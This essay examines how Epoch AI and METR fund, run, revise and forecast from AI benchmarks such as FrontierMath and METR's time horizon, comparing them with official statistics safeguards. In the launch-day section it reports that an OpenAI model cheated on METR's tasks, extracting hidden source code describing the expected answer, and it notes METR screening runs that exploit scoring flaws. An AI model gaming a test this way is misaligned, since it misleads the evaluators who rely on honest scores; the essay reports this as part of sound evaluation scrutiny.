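On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to this support and reported that many contributors had not known about it.

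Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the deal. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI did not say how much OpenAI had paid. A commenter on LessWrong used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

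The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied on LessWrong that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it. By Epoch AI's own account, the contract did not stop it from telling all of them this. OpenAI was therefore responsible for part of the secrecy, but Epoch AI could have told every contributor enough to prompt questions.

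Epoch AI's first explanations also described the 50 held-out problems differently. Besiroglu called them a safeguard that let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the organization was still developing the set and could not yet vouch for OpenAI's 25% score, though he personally thought it was genuine.

### Did the access distort the scores?

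Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. A contributing mathematician replied that even a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. It could test many small experimental models on them and keep the designs that scored best, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch AI to test finished models. This resembles early access to official statistics, except that OpenAI could use its access to improve its results as well as to learn them in advance.

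When Epoch AI tested o3 itself, the best score was about 19%. That does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible explanations: OpenAI may have given its model better tools or more computing time, and it used a set of 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290.

The economist Paul Romer was harsher, describing the episode in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* as the collapse of FrontierMath. However, researchers and AI companies continued to use the benchmark, and Epoch AI kept its right to publish unwelcome scores. The episode mainly damaged trust, because the contributors and the public had judged the benchmark without knowing who owned it.

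### Which promises has Epoch AI kept?

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. That June, Sevilla also promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. Epoch could provide equal access by publishing a benchmark or letting any company pay for access.

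Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, each with a program, called a verifier, that checks a proposed solution. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner and anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but at launch OpenAI was the only buyer.

Epoch AI has thus kept its promises on ownership and public disclosure. It has also formally kept its promise of equal access, because any company can buy what OpenAI bought, but in practice OpenAI again had access that its rivals lacked. This matters less than it did in 2024, because nobody knows the solutions, so OpenAI can't obtain them in advance. OpenAI can still check as many attempts as it likes, while anyone without a verifier has to email a solution to Epoch AI.

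No public evidence shows whether Epoch AI told all the new contributors about its funding before they began. The promises also left the original FrontierMath deal in place. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of that benchmark, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses next to the description of the problems.

### Who pays for the work

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of at least $70,000 and the organisation's larger contracts. As of November 2026, the largest donor was Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its latest general grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million. Its grants since 2022 total about $47.8 million, or about 96% of the value of all listed donations with a stated amount.

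This dependence on one donor could let the donor influence what Epoch AI measures, even if the donor never comments on a result. Coefficient Giving has earmarked some of its funding for particular projects, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres and $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. Earmarking is not improper, but a funder that pays for one dataset and not another affects which trends the public can see.

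Another donor, the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave $200,000 through the grant-making site Manifund for a pilot of a new benchmark. The benchmark was meant to help track and predict progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can.

Epoch AI also does paid work for the companies whose models it measures. Since 2024, OpenAI has paid it to develop FrontierMath, audit the benchmark's data and provide a verifier for Open Problems. Google DeepMind has paid for model evaluations, including a test of a mathematics system on FrontierMath. METR, by contrast, refuses money from AI companies. Epoch AI has also worked for two investment firms, advising Bridgewater Associates and doing research for Sequoia Capital Global Equities on a method of training AI.

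The list gives no amounts for these contracts, so readers cannot tell how much Epoch AI depends on them. By contrast, Transluce, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees, 6% from OpenAI employees and nothing from AI developers themselves.

Before it takes on a client, Epoch AI asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". Sevilla's otherwise similar list of June 2025 did not include this question. It is one of several considerations, not a stated condition of every contract. It also covers only work that Epoch AI can publish, and some clients have received private reports. An investment firm could value such a report because other investors do not have it, although Epoch AI has often published the data behind its private work.

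### Investments in AI companies

Epoch AI invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI advances quickly, AI stocks will probably rise, and it will be able to hire more people just as governments and the public need more data. If AI stagnates, Epoch AI may lose money, but fewer people will need its work.

These holdings give Epoch AI a financial interest in the industry it measures. A report of rapid growth in chip shipments could raise the price of stocks it holds, and its staff know what a report will contain before investors do. A single report will probably have little effect on a large chipmaker's share price, so the temptation may be small. But Epoch AI has not disclosed which companies it holds shares in or how much. If it holds shares in Google's parent company, for example, it partly owns a business that it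 evaluates and that pays it for work.

Other organisations that study AI have stricter rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. That rule would not help when the evaluating organisation itself owns the shares, because all its staff work for the owner. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, bars staff from owning AI-focused funds or stocks in the companies they cover, but allows broad index funds.

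The argument for investing also seems weaker now than when Epoch AI was smaller. Coefficient Giving's latest grant was more than two and a half times as large as its general grant in 2025. The stocks are supposed to provide more money as AI becomes more important, but donors are apparently willing to do that too.

### Errors in FrontierMath

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people checked the findings, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350.

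Expert mathematicians had written and checked the benchmark, so an error rate this high is embarrassing. But Epoch AI handled the revision much as a good statistical office would. It warned users a month ahead, published the number of changes and kept the old version available.

Tier 4 has since become too easy to distinguish between the newest models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4, so the model missed about one problem. By then, models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report.

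Epoch AI has already produced a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

### The 2025 forecast that came out almost exactly right

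Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast several AI benchmarks and other measures for the end of the year. Epoch AI later reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Epoch AI reported that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%.

The other forecasts were less accurate. The median forecast was 88% for a programming benchmark on which the top score was 80.9%, and 62% for a cybersecurity benchmark on which the top score was 82%.

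Forecasting and measurement overlapped in the FrontierMath question. AI Digest asked it and 353 people answered, but Epoch AI's own test supplied the result. The review's author, from Epoch AI, had also made the May 2025 prediction of more than 50%, and had thought even 75% was reasonable. The author admitted that this was wrong and suggested two reasons: the problems' official difficulty levels did not match how hard they were for models, and o3's sudden jump had made rapid progress seem more likely than it was.

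The errors that Epoch AI found a few months later suggest a third reason. Suppose models earned no points on the 42% of problems with errors, and the rest were equally difficult on average. Then the score on the sound problems would have been:

40.7% ÷ (1 − 0.42) ≈ 70%

If only a third of the problems had errors serious enough to cost models points, the score would have been about 61%. Either figure would make the author's forecast look good and the median forecast of 40% look much too low. This calculation is rough, because models may have earned points on some faulty problems. Results for the same models on the corrected test would give a better estimate. But the calculation shows that forecasters can seem right or wrong because of mistakes in the test, just as revisions to GDP can change how accurate an economic forecast looks.

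The review's results for other benchmarks also depended on unstable measurements. After publication, the reviewers changed the result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The test's makers had changed most of its tasks during the year, and about a tenth of the tasks used live web data.

### When people bet on the results

Traders have also bet on FrontierMath scores. *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?*, a listing on the trading site Accrue, describes a market with $155,000 in total trades but does not identify the exchange that ran it. The listing gives information from Epoch AI as the primary source for settling the bets, with credible news reports as an alternative. The rules did not specify which version of the benchmark counted or who had to run the test. These omissions did not matter because the best score was 40.7%, but a score near 90% could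 easily have led to a dispute.

The outcome of a market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, could depend on Epoch AI's decisions. The market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, covered the best score in 2026. In May, traders thought a score of 60–70% was most likely and gave a 4% chance to 90% or more. Under the rules, the market would switch to an updated version of Tier 4 if Epoch AI released one of comparable difficulty.

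Epoch AI's June update corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version and 100% on the new one. The update could therefore have moved the result from the bracket traders thought most likely to one they had nearly ruled out, without any progress in AI.

Before the announcement on 11 May, anyone at Epoch AI who knew about the errors had information that outside traders lacked. The same would be true of staff who saw an unpublished score or had to decide whether a disputed answer counted. There is no evidence that any of them bet on the results, but Epoch AI does not appear to have published a rule on whether staff may do so or may trade AI stocks. The statement on its funding page covers only the organisation's own investments.

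## METR

METR's time horizon is the task length at which it predicts an AI system will succeed half the time. Forecasters inside and outside METR extrapolate this figure to estimate when AI could do a month of skilled work or take over AI research. Their forecast dates can change when METR revises its measurements, even if AI progress has not changed.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates,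 often from experts.

METR gives an AI system the tools to work on a computer and runs it on each task several times, usually six according to one METR description and eight according to another. Software marks each run as a pass or a fail. Staff then look for runs in which the system exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and reviewers can change those results.

Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the decline. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

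probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 20 versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the system's predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

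The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The figure depends heavily on the type of work. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that horizons were 40–100 times shorter for computer tasks that require vision than for software tasks. METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs and have clearer criteria for success.

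Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

### Forecasts by METR's staff

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper also extrapolated this trend, under which the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in about 2030.

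Kwa later called the slope of the trend and this extrapolation the paper's most important numbers, and thought the paper had done well on them. But Kwa also reported that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after publication. A seven-month doubling time would have meant only about 2.4-fold growth (2^(9/7)), so the extrapolation already looked too slow.

In February 2026 METR published a more ambitious forecast by Kwa, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa adapted it from the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. That model predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work. Kwa cut its 33 parameters to eight and stopped using the time horizon as an input.

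Kwa's model describes a feedback loop. If AI can do a share f of the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the rest, and each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as much human labour. That is twice as much when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as much when it does 99%. The extra labour makes AI software more efficient:

rate of efficiency gain = (labour ÷ (1 − f))^a × computing power^b × efficiency^(1 − d)

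The exponents a and b determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and d determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. As efficiency and computing power grow, f rises along another logistic curve, which approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, a rate consistent with Epoch AI's estimates. Kwa ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges like these. In the median run, AI can do 99% of the research in 2032, though Kwa gives both the middle of the year and late 2032 as the date.

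Kwa called the inputs educated guesses, spent about 15 hours on the project and put little weight on the exact date. Testing the model on earlier years was probably not feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. The forecast will be hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure the share of research tasks AI can do. If METR developed a measure, it would be checking a forecast made by its own researcher.

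### The label on the forecasts

METR lists Kwa's model among its *Notes*, which it describes as "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". In another note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Kwa says that the assumptions and conclusion are personal and that others at METR disagree. This statement is more informative than a general disclaimer because it tells readers about an actual disagreement.

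As at Epoch AI, however, the label does not separate forecasts from data. METR also files its study of modelling assumptions under notes, although anyone who relies on the time horizon should read it. Kwa works on both the measurements and the forecasts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises three months' work, mentions Kwa's model in the same section as the time horizon. It attributes the model to "a METR researcher" and omits the warning about speculation.

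### How outsiders use the time horizon

The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The project depends on METR's data much as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility depends on the Office for National Statistics.

Its model needs an assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last, which would make growth faster than exponential. Kwa found that this assumption could move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and thinks the time horizon is too loosely defined to show whether doublings will get easier. Because Kwa published this criticism, forecasters at other organisations could use it too.

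Other forecasters reacted quickly to METR's revised figures in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, concluded that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post said this was a sign that artificial general intelligence could be about three years away, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

### Two revisions in early 2026

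In the January revision, version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software and concluded that the switch explained little of the change in its estimates.

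The new estimates were higher for recent models and lower for old ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR described this as 20% faster progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means a growth rate about 26% higher (165 ÷ 131 ≈ 1.26).

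METR says it had no rigid criteria for selecting the new tasks, and thinks they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Expectations of fast progress could have influenced which tasks it approved. There is no evidence that they did, and METR's choice was limited because all the added tasks came from an existing collection and had passed its quality checks.

METR handled the change fairly well by the standards of official statistics. It published the old and new estimates side by side and explained the differences. It recalculated estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, so the new series is incomplete for earlier years. Users had little warning, though Kwa wrote a week before the release that METR was probably about to update the tasks.

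The second revision, on 3 March, corrected a mistake in METR's fitting method, which had included a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models pass most of the tasks, so flattening their curves moved the 50% point to longer tasks and overstated their horizons. METR found that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier ones.

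The January revision made recent progress look faster, and the March correction made it look slower. This is mildly reassuring, because an organisation that wanted its data to support one view would have had less reason to publish the correction. But two revisions are too few to test whether METR's revisions tend to move its data towards its forecasts.

### How uncertain the estimates still are

METR also examined other reasonable choices, most of which would further lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Alternative curves reduced recent horizons by up to 35%. The leading model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

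When METR altered its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

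Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public reduced the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 have measured human times, so errors matter most for the newest models. METR cautiously calculated that correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

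Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. But METR has no equivalent of the tax records that eventually correct US jobs data with a near-complete count. Even if a revised time horizon comes from a better method, there is no such count to show whether it is more accurate.

### What a revision does to a forecast

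Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the time horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, if the trend since 2023 continues. The calculation is:

days needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes under the old version and 5 hours 20 minutes under version 1.1. Starting from that model gives:

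old version: 165 × log₂(10,020 ÷ 289) = 165 × 5.116 ≈ 844 days

version 1.1: 131 × log₂(10,020 ÷ 320) = 131 × 4.969 ≈ 651 days

The revision moves the date 193 days earlier, though the AI model is the same. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 174 of those days and the higher starting point for the other 19. A forecaster who checked only the latest model's score would therefore miss most of the effect.

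This example illustrates a revision and is not a current forecast, because newer models have overtaken Opus 4.5 and the March correction changed the estimates again. Lowering the starting horizon by 20% would add about 42 days even if the doubling time stayed at 131 days.

A forecaster's choice of which years to include can affect the forecast more than the revision does. METR published doubling times for three periods, and the same calculation gives a different result for each.

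| Models included | Old doubling time | Days to 167 hours | New doubling time | Days to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1,003 | 196 days | 974 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 844 | 131 days | 651 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 558 | 89 days | 442 |

The new doubling time since 2019 combines old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest. Under version 1.1, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the projected wait by 532 days. It isn't obvious which period to use, because a longer one has more data but a shorter one reflects any speed-up in progress sooner.

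The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 under version 1.1 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, a forecast from the low end gives 770 days and one from the high end gives 495. The revision was large enough to change a headline date, but that date was already uncertain by more than six months.

Nobody could settle such a forecast with METR's current tasks, because METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and none of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR would first need harder tasks, and its choice of tasks could affect when the forecast appeared to come true. Forecasters would be safest agreeing in advance what will happen if the test changes.

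### Open data without a release calendar

METR publishes the code for its analysis, the raw results and a dated log of updates, so outsiders can refit the curves, try other assumptions and see when METR changed something. They can't rerun the full test, because most of the tasks are private. Keeping tasks private makes it harder for AI companies to train on the answers, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement of whether the tasks are fair.

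METR has no release calendar. Its policy is to publish an estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure. This should prevent METR from withholding a finished result because the result is unwelcome, but METR decides when a result is finished. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and some results take much longer to appear.

METR also skips some models. As of August 2026, the last entry in its log was from 8 May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It says it can't promise comprehensive coverage and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. A trend fitted to these data therefore depends partly on which models METR had the time and interest to test.

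METR has something like a firewall inside the organisation. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Unreleased AI models get animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and only researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. METR also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

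METR wrote these rules mainly to protect companies' secrets, but the rules also keep most of its staff from seeing results early. The rules don't stop the people who run an evaluation from forecasting its result or later trends. The warning about prediction markets appears in a list of mistakes that are easy to make, so it is weaker than a clear ban on betting.

Rules about who may see data also depend on computer security, as the leak of the UK Budget forecast showed. In its *Updates*, METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

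### Money and personal interests

Most of METR's income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, whereas Epoch AI has. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. This closes a loophole that would let employees, who may own shares in their employer, fund METR personally.

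METR's donors include foundations, pooled funds, technology entrepreneurs and people from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This funding makes it easier for METR to refuse company money, though large donors could still influence which subjects it studies.

AI companies give METR large amounts of free usage credits, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The credits are less worrying than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them, but they still save it money. More importantly, METR needs companies to let it test unreleased models, and a company that disliked an assessment could end that access even if it had never given METR any money.

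METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict but doesn't remove it. The donation rule doesn't address the conflict for staff who might want to work for a company they assess. The 2025 time horizon paper lists at least one author's affiliation as Anthropic, with a note that the work was done at METR. Moves like this are common in a small field and not improper, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to criticise it.

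### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff employee-like access. Six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

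Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test better than the operational part. Its evaluators can look for work elsewhere if the arrangement ends, but they can't finish an assessment without Anthropic's data, and some now do their assessment work in Anthropic's offices and on its computers.

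The first major results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

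METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than the secrecy clause in Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract with OpenAI.

The redactions still make the estimate for Anthropic hard to check. Readers can't see most of the evidence behind it, whereas they can download METR's time-horizon results and fit a different curve. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. Readers have no good way to judge how different that conclusion might have been.

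Some evidence suggests that METR used its access independently. On the same day, it published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company would have been unlikely to choose that second finding for itself. The review does not show whether METR would have been harsher without a relationship to protect. The best check on that would be a second evaluator with equal access.

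## Which rules could transfer to AI trend groups

Many safeguards in official statistics were introduced after a particular failure, such as the cotton leak of 1905. An AI trend group has little reason to copy a safeguard unless the group could fail in a similar way. The table compares eight of these safeguards with what Epoch AI and METR do now. The costs are rough estimates for an organisation of a few dozen people, such as METR, which lists 27 technical staff and six people in operations.

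| Rule | Where it comes from | Problem it solves | What the AI groups do now | Cost to a small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release calendar and equal access | UK statistics office, US crop reports | Convenient timing, trading on early figures | No calendar at METR; OpenAI has privileged access to part of FrontierMath | Slower results, less news coverage |
| Methods fixed before testing, old and new versions run in parallel | UK Code, UNECE model law | Choosing the method that gives the expected answer | Both publish old and new versions; METR had no rigid criteria for choosing new tasks | Staff time for a plan, computing time to test models twice |
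| Separate sign-off for data and forecasts | Bank of England | Forecasters ruling on disputed results | Some researchers do both jobs | A second qualified reviewer for each release |
| Revision log | UK Code, INSEE | Revisions that drift towards a forecast | METR keeps a dated log; Epoch AI does not always separate causes | An hour or two per release |
| Long-term funding at arm's length | OBR settlement, Georgiou's proposal | Funders rewarding welcome results | Both rely on donors; Epoch AI also takes company contracts | Little to run, but hard to negotiate |
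| Limits on investments and bets | US crop law of 1909 | Profiting from unpublished results | METR warns staff about prediction markets; Epoch AI owns AI shares | Lost returns, harder recruitment |
| Outside scoring of forecasts | Dutch CPB, UK OBR | Settling one's own forecasts | Epoch AI's own test has settled forecasts by its staff | A few hours per disputed forecast |
| Outside regulator | UK Office for Statistics Regulation | Promises that nobody enforces | None, though the UK's voluntary scheme is open to them | Probably the highest: reports, fees and staff time |

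### What does not carry over

No law protects the AI groups. Congress gave the US Energy Information Administration the right to publish a forecast without another official's approval, whereas METR has to negotiate similar freedom with each company. AI groups also cannot compel anyone to supply data. Employers must file the tax records that are eventually used to correct the US jobs figures, but no company has to give METR a model to test.

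Early access also works differently. Britain's Office for National Statistics has the inflation figures first and decides who else may see them. The company that makes a new AI model has it before METR does, usually has its own test scores, and decides whether METR can test the model before its public release. An equal-access rule could govern what METR does with its results, but not what the company already knows.

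Trend groups could not publish a 12-month calendar of model results, because companies decide when to launch their models. METR published summaries of pre-launch evaluations on 26 June and 22 September 2026, dates that depended on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans. But much of the work on trends does not depend on a launch. METR's newest measurements appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR files as a fourth-quarter update. METR could announce the dates of such updates a year ahead, and Epoch AI could do the same for its data on chips.

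### A launch day with and without a release rule

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) is one example of current launch practice. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and its raw reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report.

While running its usual tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none robust. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI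 GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* summarised the result as a range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours.

The choice matters enormously to a forecaster. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023 under version 1.1 of its tasks. The wait until it reaches a working month of 167 hours is then:

from 11.3 hours: 131 × log₂(167 ÷ 11.3) ≈ 509 days

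from 71 hours: 131 × log₂(167 ÷ 71) ≈ 162 days

Starting from 270 hours, the forecast has already come true.

The test had failed to give a clear answer, but METR still had to tell readers how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It concluded from other scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was sensible, but nobody should use the trend to interpret a result and then count the same result as evidence for the trend.

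Suppose METR had a release rule that required it to publish a standing plan before getting access to any new model. The plan would specify the version of the tasks, the number of runs, how METR will treat cheating, and which figure will be the headline. It would also specify what METR will publish if a result is beyond the range its tasks can measure, such as "above 16 hours" with no single number. The company would have five working days to check the draft for trade secrets, but no right to approve it.

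During testing, two reviewers decide which runs involved cheating. Neither has published a forecast of the time horizon, and neither sees the overall score while deciding. METR releases the result at a fixed hour on the second Wednesday after the launch, or announces and explains a delay at that time. Its forecasters get the result when everyone else does. They publish anything they write about the trend separately, under their own names.

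For GPT-5.6 Sol, the plan might well have produced the same headline figure, because METR already had a standard rule for cheating. But readers would have had evidence that METR decided how to treat the disputed runs before it saw how much the result depended on them. The drawback is that OpenAI's own scores would have dominated the news for up to two weeks. METR would also need an exception for urgent warnings, because it should not hold back evidence of a serious danger until the second Wednesday.

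Companies would have to accept weaker rights over publication. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review was only about confidentiality, and reports that the review changed no conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could similarly veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, unlike in METR's November assessment of the company. Companies are evidently willing to negotiate these terms, and stating them briefly at the top of every report would take little effort.

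### Fixing methods before the results

Government institutes that test AI have begun to recommend some of the same practices. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published its first guidance, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* endorses preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model. It also recommends version numbers that distinguish a new design from a small fix. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the members had already agreed in February that evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they begin.

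Under the guidance, evaluators should also split their test questions. They adjust prompts and settings on one part, typically 70–80% of the questions, and report the final score only on the 20–30% they have not looked at. Otherwise they could keep adjusting until the score seemed right. Version 1.1 of METR's tasks had 31 that take people at least eight hours, so a split would leave only six to nine of them for the final score. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and leaves tests of AI agents, METR's speciality, largely to other documents.

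Running old and new versions of a measure in parallel is also harder for AI trend groups than for statistical offices. A statistical office can usually recalculate last year's inflation from stored prices, but METR has to run the old models again, and some are no longer available. A group could ask companies to keep retired models accessible to evaluators for a few years, which would probably help more than free credits.

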